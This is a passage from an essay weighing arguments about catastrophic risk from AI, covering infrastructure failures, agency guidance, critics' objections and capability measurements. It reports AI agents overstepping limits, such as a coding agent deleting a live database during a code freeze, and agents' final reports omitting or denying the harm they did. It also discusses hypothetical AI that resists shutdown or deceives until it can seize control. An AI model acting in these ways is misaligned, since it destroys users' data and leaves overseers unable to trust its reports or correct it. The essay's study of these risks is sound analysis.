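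Operators who buy the same model also share its faults. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals in several countries. That wasn't an AI failure either, but a widely used model could fail in the same way. If ten power companies each rely on a forecasting model with a 1% chance of a serious error on any day, the expected total is 0.1 errors a day, whether they use ten unrelated models or share one. But the chance that all ten go wrong on the same day rises from 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion, with unrelated models to one in a hundred with a shared model whose errors strike every user at once. A grid keeps enough spare capacity to survive losing one large power station, but not ten.

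The next mechanism is slower, because staff gradually lose skills they stop practising when AI does the work well. In a hypothetical control room, ten operators handle 200 disturbances a year by hand, an average of 20 each. If AI handles 198 of them, that average falls to one every five years, and the remaining disturbances are probably those that were too hard for the AI. The operators' loss of skill doesn't show while the AI works. CISA lists this loss of manual skill among the risks, along with staff misreading the AI's output and being distracted by false alarms.

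Finally, failures can spread between systems that depend on each other, and each failure can prolong the others. For example, an AI forecast might underestimate the evening's demand for electricity, so the power company schedules too little generation and has to cut off some districts. Phone masts there switch to batteries, which run down before the power returns. Repair crews then lose phone service, so the repairs take longer and the water pumps stay off longer too.

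A mild example occurred in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis can cross a junction with dead lights, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff first. This check normally works when one car needs it, but hundreds of cars met the same problem at once. According to Waymo, the surge in requests created a backlog, and stationary taxis added to the congestion until the company suspended the service.

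### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, has tried to connect disruptions such as blackouts and traffic jams to the end of the human race. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she calls the usual picture *decisive* risk, in which a superintelligence causes an existential catastrophe in one abrupt event. Hawking had this kind in mind. With *accumulative* risk, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which are trivial individually but significant in total.

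Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated material has made public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens ever more closely, and networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids. People could cope with any one of these problems, but together they leave society with little money, trust or spare capacity for the next emergency.

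The distinction is useful because someone who watches only for a rogue superintelligence would miss the gradual route. Kasirzadeh also hopes that it will reconcile people who worry about extinction with people who worry about the harms of existing AI, since on this view the second can grow into the first. But a story that strings many troubles together becomes less probable with each one added, even as it becomes more vivid. The hypothesis also requires damage to build up faster than people repair it. Suppose AI adds 5 points of damage a year to some scale of fragility, and society repairs a share *r* of whatever has accumulated. The damage then levels off at

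5 / *r*.

If people repair a quarter of the damage each year, it levels off at 20 points, and if they repair a twentieth, it levels off at 100. No one knows whether 100 is past the point of no return, and Kasirzadeh leaves it to others to work out where such thresholds lie. Steady harm from AI need not end in collapse, but it could if the harm also destroys people's ability to make repairs, for example through the loss of manual skills. The claim that AI does this kind of harm therefore matters most.

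### What AI already runs

In power and water, AI mostly gives advice. CISA sorts examples by how close they are to the machinery. In the business offices, language models and agents help with workflow and analyse data that staff have exported from the plant. Nearer the machinery, smaller predictive models study sensor readings, estimate when equipment will need maintenance, and alert operators to early signs of a fault. AI has direct control only at the lowest level, where some modern controllers run small, pre-trained models for narrow tasks such as balancing loads or keeping a process in a known safe state. None of the examples is a language model that opens valves or breakers by itself. The examples include potential uses as well as established ones, so they don't show how common each use is.

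Mistakes usually do less harm when AI only gives advice than when it controls equipment. In a hypothetical case from CISA, AI predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, with the aim of cutting downtime by a quarter. The risk, according to CISA, is that the company replaces a part too early. An AI that controlled the generator with the same error rate could damage it. But advice can become control, with no change to the software, if staff start approving every recommendation without reading it.

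Finance and transport have gone further. Trading programs buy and sell without a person approving each order, as they did in 2010, and banks' fraud-detection models block card payments on their own. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities. Most of this software is built for a single task, unlike the general models that worry Russell.

Agents may be changing what AI is put in charge of. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six security agencies from five countries write that agents "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors". They don't say how many agents there are or what they do. This gap is worrying because the description would fit both an agent that schedules meetings at a power company and one that switches its circuits.

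### Accidents rebuilt in the laboratory

The best evidence on what agents do with authority comes from ordinary computing, where they already have plenty of it. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database even though the customer had ordered a freeze on changes. The deletion was attributed in the accident report to the agent's development work and the live site sharing one database. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) at Texas A&M University tested that explanation in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They rebuilt the situation offline with 1,206 synthetic records, then made a second version that differed only in giving the tests a temporary database. Models wiped the records in about half the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 sessions with the temporary one, so the shared database was a cause.

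Using a method they call ROGUE-AI, they built 108 such replications from 253 incident reports, covering 96 accidents. They ran five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek through each version three times. An ordinary program, not a model, checked whether harm had occurred. Depending on the model, agents caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and at most 1% of sessions without it.

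Wang and colleagues also report that they reproduced the harm in 89% of their 108 replications, which is less alarming than it sounds. The five models in the main runs reproduced it in 57, and a single harmful session was enough to count. Older or weaker models reproduced it in another 23, and the last 16 came after the team had revised the test, for instance by giving the agent more turns. On 63 of the replications, a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five. The team also tried OpenAI's and Anthropic's own coding products on ten destructive accidents, and the products repeated only one.

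The causes of the accidents support the argument about authority. In 62 of the 72 accidents that did harm outside a laboratory, there was no attacker, and the agent missed an ordinary hazard while doing its job. In 23 cases it acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong database, and in 21 it took a drastic step for which a human employee would have needed confirmation or faced a limit. In each of these cases, a mistake and permission to carry it out were enough to do harm, without a hostile goal.

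All five models did harm in the same 18 of the 108 replications. If they had failed independently at the observed rates, all five would have failed together in at most about two. The models tend to fail in the same cases, so buying them from different companies may protect a power grid less than the calculation with ten unrelated models suggests.

The team also changed one thing at a time in the replications that the models repeated most, to see what would have prevented the harm. The ranges below cover the five models.

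| Change | Sessions with harm |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| Neutral note of the same length as the warning | 83–98% |
| Existing rule repeated in the user's message | 67–80% |
| Safe method available but not mentioned | 67–100% |
| Safe method named in the task | 17–60% |
| Warning that names the hazard and its consequence | 2.5–62% |

A specific warning helped a lot, at least for some models, while repeating a rule helped little. But people can only write such a warning if they know about the hazard, and the accidents happened because nobody had anticipated it. Asking a person to confirm each risky action worked without such foresight, and so did tracking where data came from before letting an agent send it anywhere. None of the five models did any harm under either precaution, although two did when the team designed attacks to get around the data tracking.

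None of the ten settings that Wang and colleagues studied involved industrial control, so their harm rates don't directly measure the risk at power stations. A plant has physical safeguards that a database lacks, but its operators can't restore a burst pipe from a backup. The finding about unreported harm probably does apply to plants. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions, the final message from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm. An operator who relies on an agent's own account of what it did may not learn that anything is wrong.

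### Official guidance and law

American rules for AI in infrastructure are mostly advice. In November 2024 the Department of Homeland Security published a framework covering sixteen sectors, which InformationWeek's *DHS Releases Secure AI Framework for Critical Infrastructure* (2024) describes as voluntary. The framework gives roles to everyone involved, including cloud providers, AI developers and the owners and operators of infrastructure, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024).

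The December 2025 guidance is also voluntary but much more specific. CISA advises operators to ask first whether they need AI, since an older method may be enough. It considers language models almost certainly unfit to make safety decisions in a plant. It advises operators to restrict active control by AI unless a person is in the loop, and to send data out to the AI instead of giving the AI a permanent connection into the plant. It also recommends setting thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control.

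The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners went further on agents in May 2026. They recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access to critical systems. In one of their examples, an agent told to maximise a server's running time might disable security updates because these require a restart. Russell's polluted river is a larger example of the same problem. In a passage quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals, they tell organisations to put "resilience, reversibility, and risk containment over efficiency gains" until standards mature. The advice is sensible, but the agencies also say that agents already support "mission-critical capabilities", so some operators had evidently gone beyond low-risk tasks before the advice appeared.

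The European Union's binding AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers must manage the risks, keep logs and make it possible for people to oversee and stop the system. These duties were due to begin in August 2026. In July 2026 an amending law, which the National Law Review described in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other safety laws already cover. The high-risk category is also narrow. It excludes trading programs, and it may exclude a model that only forecasts demand, even though a bad forecast can start a blackout.

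### Can ordinary engineering contain the risk?

Infrastructure operators can reply that they have dealt with unreliable components before. They put hard limits on what a controller may do, introduce it in stages, and keep a way to run the plant by hand. Utilities are also slow to adopt new technology, which gives them time to learn.

Hard limits have the best record. During the Flash Crash, futures prices stopped falling after an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading for five seconds. The safeguard acted faster than any person could, and it worked without identifying why prices were falling. Similarly, a water plant can have an independent cut-off that stops the chlorine above a set dose, whatever the AI orders. But such a limit works only on a quantity that an engineer thought to limit, and a bad forecast breaks no limit. Stopping can also be harmful. An exchange can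 close for five seconds with little harm, but a power station that shuts down safely still produces no power. If one shared fault trips the limits at many stations, the shutdowns cause a blackout.

Human approval is another kind of limit, but its perfect score in the Texas experiments overstates how well it works. Wang and colleagues used a simulated user who approved only what the task required and never got tired. Even so, the OpenAI model they give figures for finished its task in 7 of 27 sessions with confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 with no defence. A manager who sees such a drop will be tempted to remove the check, and the staff who remain may face a queue like Waymo's.

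Staged adoption is good at catching common faults but bad at catching rare ones. If a model has a dangerous fault that appears on one day in a thousand, a 300-day trial at one plant has a 74% chance of missing it, since 0.999³⁰⁰ is about 0.74. If fifty plants then adopt the model and the fault strikes each independently, it will appear somewhere every 20 days on average, and the industry will soon learn about it with limited damage. But if the trigger is shared, such as a heatwave unlike anything in the training data, the plants could have an excellent record for perhaps three years before all fifty fail on the same day.

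That leaves running the plant by hand, which protects against every fault in the AI, even unforeseen ones, as long as enough people can still do it. A company with 30 pumping stations and eight people who can each run one by hand can keep eight stations going. After a local failure it can borrow crews from its neighbours, but if they use the same model, they will need their crews themselves. A utility can test this fallback by switching the AI off for a day while everything else is working.

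## The argument that the worries are overstated

Engineers who trust cut-offs and manual controls agree that AI in a power station needs containing, but many of Hawking's critics think he and his successors were wrong about the danger itself or greatly exaggerated it. Their reasons differ, so a good answer to one critic may not answer the others. One thinks human-level AI may already exist but sees no reason for it to kill anybody. Others expect AI to be adopted slowly, over decades. Some accept that AI could contribute to a disaster that kills hundreds of millions of people but object to talk of extinction.

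### The early replies and the question of distance

The earliest replies were mild. Rollo Carpenter, the dissenter in the BBC's 2014 report, disagreed with Hawking about whether people would stay in charge, but largely agreed with him about what was coming. In a notice for Imperial College London, Ingram named Murray Shanahan, a professor there, as one of many academics with a "less pessimistic outlook". Someone with that outlook could still be quite worried, since even giving extinction a one-in-ten chance would be less pessimistic than the headlines about Hawking.

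Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, said in 2015 that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Overpopulation there might be a serious problem in a few hundred years, he said, but nobody had landed on the planet yet. He was claiming both that the danger was remote and that nobody could usefully work on it so early.

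The claim that the danger is distant has become harder to defend. In 2015 LeCun, a prominent sceptic, ran AI research at Facebook. In 2026 the same company's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, announced that "Superintelligence is arriving" and warned that people could lose control of machines that improve themselves, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Wang's statement doesn't establish when superintelligence will arrive, since his company sells AI and he was reacting to a rival's unverified claim to have solved a famous problem in mathematics. But even the sceptics with the most detailed case today talk about decades rather than centuries.

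Ng's other claim has held up better, because early safety research can focus on the wrong kind of machine. Russell answered that a fairer comparison would be a plan to move all of humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there. People can also think the danger is remote without ignoring it. In its reply to Hawking, The Conversation quoted the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, who saw "no prospect of very intelligent machines in the near future" in 1967 but still wanted many people to start thinking about the dangers. He expected the change to be sudden, and thought researchers might go from having no practical experience of serious machine intelligence to having a very intelligent machine in about a month.

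### Whether a clever machine would want power

LeCun's best-known argument is that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote in 2019 that humans seek power because they evolved as social animals, for whom rank affected survival, and that AI has no such history. LeCun often cites orangutans, which are clever, live mostly alone and show little interest in dominating each other.

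This argument is a good answer to the hostile robots of film, but it is weaker against Omohundro and Bostrom, who never assumed a drive to dominate. Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off only because it can't play chess while it is off. LeCun replies that engineers would have to be remarkably stupid to give a powerful machine such an open-ended goal without guardrails. The dispute is then about engineering rather than psychology, and Russell doubts that anyone can write guardrails that cover everything people care about. Processes other than evolution can also make a system persistent. Training that rewards finished tasks, for example, might teach an agent to get around obstacles even if it has no interest in rank.

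LeCun also expects defences to keep up. In an interview analysed in *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), he predicted that everyone will have an AI assistant at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them. The assistant would block such attempts much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He also thinks breakthroughs will spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

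A spam filter that stops 99.9% of a million spam messages still lets 1,000 through, which is tolerable because one bad email rarely ruins anyone. Whether the same failure rate is tolerable elsewhere depends on how much harm one successful attack can do. Defenders also can't always act as fast as software. A water company may need months to replace a faulty pump controller after an attacker has found the flaw.

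### Slow adoption and human control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, present the fullest alternative to Hawking's view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so "normal" doesn't mean trivial. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they conceded that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. In a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan even included existential threats among the "valid things to worry about".

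In their argument about speed, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, making products, and adopting those products, each of which takes time. Electricity barely affected productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Adoption is slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. They looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts what people will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most used decades-old statistical methods.

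Hospitals have had good reason to be careful with AI. The health-software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool partly based its predictions on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Ordinary office workers also used AI less than headlines implied. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

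Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they argue that capability is dangerous only if it turns into power over the world. People who fear superintelligence mostly assume that it will get that power, so they try to give it good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead prevent it from getting the power, by having developers and operators limit each system's access to what its task requires, audit and monitor it, make its actions reversible, and install automatic cut-offs. They don't want a person to approve every step, because they expect that reviewers would rubber-stamp the decisions or that anyone who required approval would lose to less careful competitors.

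Narayanan and Kapoor also think that a badly behaved system would never reach a position of authority. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they put it in charge of a factory. This fairly describes how careful firms give more responsibility to both machines and people. The argument is weaker against Bostrom's digits-of-pi machine, which behaves properly until it no longer needs human help. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a model's insides, though they admit that how much this helps depends on the design and on investment in the research.

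To their credit, they made testable predictions. They expect that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The persuasion prediction is narrower than it looks. A chatbot that raised more money than professional fundraisers wouldn't refute it, because people often give to charity willingly.

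The most direct reply comes from forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who expect AI to start improving itself in a runaway loop within two to ten years. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, they argue that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, when the boldest ones set the pace. While hospitals held meetings about sepsis tools, doctors began typing cases into ChatGPT, and one study found that 76% used it for clinical decisions. Another found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars, which took over two decades to develop, as evidence of a speed limit. The forecasters answer that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay may only mean that AI currently learns inefficiently. They agree that progress will be gradual in the sense of being continuous, but they expect it to be very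 fast.

Their adoption figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because they measure how much AI is used, not how much authority it has. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan can ignore the answer. Their point about the AI companies is much stronger, because these companies face little regulation of how they use their own models and can put a new one to work on AI research without waiting for any hospital or factory to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate this objection by arguing that harm comes from deploying AI, not from developing it. But a company that lets AI agents do its research has already deployed them, inside the organisation where a loop of self-improvement would begin.

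Slow adoption doesn't hold back attackers either, as Kapoor and Narayanan accept in a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. A criminal has no staff to retrain or regulator to satisfy. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk. They propose building resilience through measures that include AI-assisted security testing for such places, rewards for people who report software flaws, and better screening of synthetic biology orders. They oppose restricting the models themselves, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. But resilience requires competent government, and they acknowledge that the US federal government isn't known for competence.

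Two omissions limit the "normal technology" view as a reply to Hawking. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI, partly because so much of it is classified, but autonomous weapons were the near-term danger in Hawking's 2014 article. They also describe what they consider the median outcome without giving probabilities. Someone could give them a 90% chance of being right about everything and still be left with a 10% chance of something much worse.

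Keeping power away from machines may not be enough to keep people in control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes people losing control from an AI gaining it, and treats control as a matter of degree, from one person's life up to humanity as a whole. For example, officials at a finance ministry could sign budgets that AI systems have drafted and nobody on the staff can follow any longer. They would have lost control of the budget even though no machine had seized it, and the ministry may have passed every audit. Russell's worry about a civilisation that forgets how to run itself describes the same kind of loss, and access limits do little to prevent it.

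### Evidence that has not arrived

Narayanan and Kapoor argue mostly from how societies adopt technology, whereas El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues from what AI has failed to do. El Louadi, who teaches at the University of Tunis, compared the chain of events described by Good and Bostrom with the record up to November 2025 and found that none of those events had happened. He found that no system had kept improving itself without human help, and that people had devised every major design advance since 2023. He concludes that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make everyone more sceptical that one will happen.

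He is right that absence counts for something. How much it counts depends on how soon the theory led people to expect an explosion. Take someone who gave the theory a 20% chance, and who thought that, if it was true, there was a 10% chance of an explosion by 2025. When none happens, her confidence should fall to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18%.

If she had thought the theory made an intelligence explosion by 2025 90% likely, her confidence in the theory should fall to about 2%, since none has happened. Good expected his machine within the twentieth century, so confidence in his prediction should fall by roughly as much. Hawking allowed a hundred years from 2015, so confidence in his should fall very little.

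El Louadi's two graphs are weaker evidence than the absence of observed self-improvement. One shows AI progress as a smooth line, with no upward turn that might indicate self-improvement. But he used a standard formula to predict performance from the growth in computing power, rather than plotting test results, so the line would have been smooth however the models had performed. The other graph shows that yearly gains on a multiple-choice exam called MMLU fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while research spending rose steeply. But scores can't go above 100, so a model that halved its errors every year might go from 60 to 80, then 90, then 95, and its gains would shrink even though it was improving at a steady rate. His record also ends in November 2025, which is a long time ago in this field.

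He sorts risks into observable ones, such as job losses, and speculative ones, such as a hostile superintelligence. The distinction is less clear than he suggests, because his figure for job losses, 300 million jobs "at risk", is also a forecast.

Narayanan and Kapoor use "speculative" more carefully, for a risk that may or may not be zero when further research could settle which. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then settled whether it would. Nuclear war is different, because we can't find out by measurement whether it is coming. They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. The definition is useful, but a speculative risk needn't be small. Astronomers could measure YR4's path without bringing it any closer, whereas developers may find out how a superintelligence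 behaves only by building one.

The complaint that the theory is untestable has more substance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 analysis of how AI might bring civilisation down, illustrates the problem with an equation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines a gap

*G* = *C*(AI) − *C*(control),

where *C*(AI) stands for what AI systems can do that matters, and *C*(control) for people's combined ability to understand, monitor and interrupt them. It then concedes that neither quantity has an agreed measure, and that a widening gap would not by itself establish that control was inadequate. So the equation is shorthand for a worry, and nobody can put numbers into it. Researchers can still measure parts of the worry, such as how often agents exceed their permissions and how soon anyone notices, and critics are entitled to ask believers to stake something on the results.

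Optimists and pessimists might still read the results differently. Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on a popular technology podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. They paired the optimistic conclusions with the pessimistic ones and found a real contradiction in 82% of 9,182 pairs. The speakers mostly disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what. They rarely disagreed about current facts, and moral values weren't the main cause of disagreement.

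LeCun's interview is useful to read alongside one by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who believes that nobody can control a superintelligence for ever. Koçak and colleagues found that the two agree about the present state of the technology and consider human extinction unacceptable, but disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people can recover from failures. This disagreement affects what each man can accept as evidence. LeCun points out that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy considers that record irrelevant because extinction allows no second attempt. He compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine, so examples of well-behaved chatbots, however many, could not refute his claim.

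The podcast study has limits. Podcast guests aren't a fair sample of experts, and the language models had to supply at least one unstated premise for 76% of all the conclusions. Two human coders checked the results for thirty speakers.

### Disaster without extinction

Some critics accept much of the worry and reject only its most extreme form. The clearest case is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticising AI companies' claims about language models. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) responds to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic and had told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humans might not be here in five years. Marcus agrees that AI is already doing harm, that superintelligence will presumably come eventually, and that at least some people in the companies sincerely fear it. One of them, Evan Hubinger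 of Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

Marcus objects to the last step. Even if superintelligent machines did want to take over, he argues, someone would still have to explain how they would kill every human being, and he has never seen a good explanation. He thinks people who write these scenarios underrate humanity and know nothing about how wars work.

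Yudkowsky and Soares would answer with their Stockfish comparison. It is a reasonable argument about who would win a struggle, but a poor one about annihilation, because the losers can survive in large numbers, and killing everyone is physically much harder than defeating them. However, a permanent loss of control over the future would also be an existential catastrophe, and Marcus's demand for a credible war plan is a weaker objection to that risk. His title also disputes a forecast for 2030 that Hawking never made.

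Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, is more dismissive. He told Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, that extinction by AI is a "made-up risk" from science fiction, and ranked it with aliens landing tomorrow, though he has also argued that human-level general AI may already be here. Films may well explain why the fear spreads so easily, but they have no bearing on whether Good was right about machines that design machines. The comparison with aliens is also poor, because several large companies are trying to build superintelligence.

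Two writers for Breakthrough Journal, who have spent much of their careers arguing against predictions of environmental doom, make a more useful version of this criticism. They claim no expertise in AI, but in their experience new risks usually look a lot like old ones, and the remedies are easier to find and less sweeping than either the people predicting doom or their critics suppose. They write that software can do terrible damage without a will of its own, because governments and criminals can use it. They also think extinction is a bad test of what matters. In 2025 the research organisation RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few warheads, but such a war might still kill hundreds of millions of people.

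This is right, and it gives Hawking's defenders most of the support they need to call the risk "catastrophic". The new risk's resemblance to nuclear war is also of limited reassurance.

The same writers call misalignment incoherent because people use the term both for a model that obeys an order to make a bioweapon and for one that disobeys an order not to hack a website. Most of the confusion goes away when the speaker specifies whose intentions count. The model that makes the bioweapon follows its user's intentions but violates its developer's. The writers also say that every high-profile incident has involved models under test, but Replit's coding agent was a commercial product when it deleted a customer's database during a code freeze, clearly against the customer's wishes.

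### Who gains from the story

Many people in the AI industry talk about catastrophic risk, and the science writer Philip Ball thinks that the story serves them. His *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) argues that technology companies have spent years presenting their founders as men of special genius, whose creations the rest of us can't understand. The claim that their machines might end the world adds to that flattering image. The companies also present technical progress as something like a law of nature, so that nobody asks whether to continue. Ball complains that journalists treat the makers of AI as the natural authorities on its dangers, and he thinks critics should challenge this framing before they argue about probabilities.

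Others have described how AI companies might benefit from these warnings. Marcus claims that investors put in billions more each time someone warns that AI will kill us all. El Louadi thinks the largest firms use the threat to present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety, which helps them escape antitrust and privacy rules.

None of this fits Hawking, who had no AI company, or Good and Solomonoff, who wrote before there was an industry to promote. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. The supposed motive also varies with who describes it. Marcus says the warnings bring in money, but Breakthrough Journal's writers mention a suspicion that companies call for a slowdown because they want to spend less. An explanation that covers both raising money and wanting to spend less doesn't predict much.

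If a company's motives would lead it to issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning is not evidence either way. Discounting it removes apparent support for the danger but adds no evidence against it, and Good's and Bostrom's reasoning is as strong as before.

Marcus makes a better point when he accepts that the insiders are sincere but questions how far their knowledge extends. People who train models for a living have an advantage in judging what the next model will do. But any estimate of the chance of extinction also depends on armies, epidemics and how governments behave in an emergency. Model developers may know very little about these subjects, and the same is true of Hawking, a physicist who studied black holes.

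### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harm

Many critics think the warnings do harm, even if unintentionally. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how people assess risk in public, discusses their editorial at length. On this view attention is scarce, and ministers who spend time on superintelligence have less for biased software, disinformation or unemployment. This complaint could hold even if the danger is real, since a real danger can also crowd out other matters. Researchers can test it because it is a claim about how people behave.

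Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, did so in three online experiments in 2024, which they reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The 10,800 participants were 3,000 Americans recruited in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the items would differ only in content.

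Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely those harms are within ten years, and how large the impact would be. If warnings of extinction distract people, those who read them should rate present harms lower than the control group does. The changes were as follows:

| Rating, after reading about existential risk | Change in an earlier study | Change in Study 3 |
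|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5 scale) | +0.28 (Study 1) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5 scale) | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10 scale) | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10 scale) | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of existential harm. Five of the six changes in perceived immediate harm were increases, the opposite of what distraction would cause, though most are small enough to be chance. The exception is a drop of 0.42 in Study 2. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and three or four of that many tests would look significant by luck at the usual 5% threshold even if no effect existed. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed significance. The larger Study 3 didn't reproduce it. A rough calculation from the published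 figures puts the true effect there between −0.18 and +0.40, which excludes a drop as big as the one in Study 2.

People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. So the experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary readers stop caring about bias or jobs.

These results are much weaker evidence about the distraction that critics fear most. Participants read five items once and answered straight away, whereas the critics are complaining about years of coverage, which the control group had also lived through. Participants could also rate every danger highly, while a legislature with limited time has to choose among them. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes put the finding more cautiously than the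 paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

Some campaigners have the opposite complaint, that extinction doesn't hold the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for advocacy and communications groups, argue that extinction warnings have failed to produce lasting public pressure, and that concern rises more when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health.

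Concern about extinction may still divert money and parliamentary time from present harms. Marcus estimates that groups worried about extinction have raised close to a billion dollars, perhaps more. Whether this reduced funding for work on present harms depends on what the donors would otherwise have supported, and a donor who gives to prevent extinction might never have considered giving to a campaign against biased hiring software. To find out, researchers would have to follow budgets, hearings and laws over several years.

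## Whether AI is approaching the systems Hawking described

Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars only works if superhuman AI is very far away. Nobody can measure directly how far away it is, because nobody knows what it takes to build such a system. But people can measure whether AI can do longer and harder tasks than before, and whether it has started to speed up its own development. The second measurement is more relevant to Hawking's warning, because he told the BBC that full AI would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate".

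### The length of task AI can finish

The best-known measurement comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Its researchers proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current procedure. METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to attempt more than a hundred tasks, and usually takes an average of the successful times as the length of each task. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results, which has roughly the form

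P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. With *h* at two hours and *b* at 1, the agent succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks, half of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

People often misread the time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take humans, not how long the AI works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is also an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. On tasks near that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also says the human times are those of a capable newcomer. Someone who already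 knows the project would often be much faster.

The first five horizons below come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Lee (2026). The figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from METR's chart of May 2026. The last one comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report by The Information on METR's November update.

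| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
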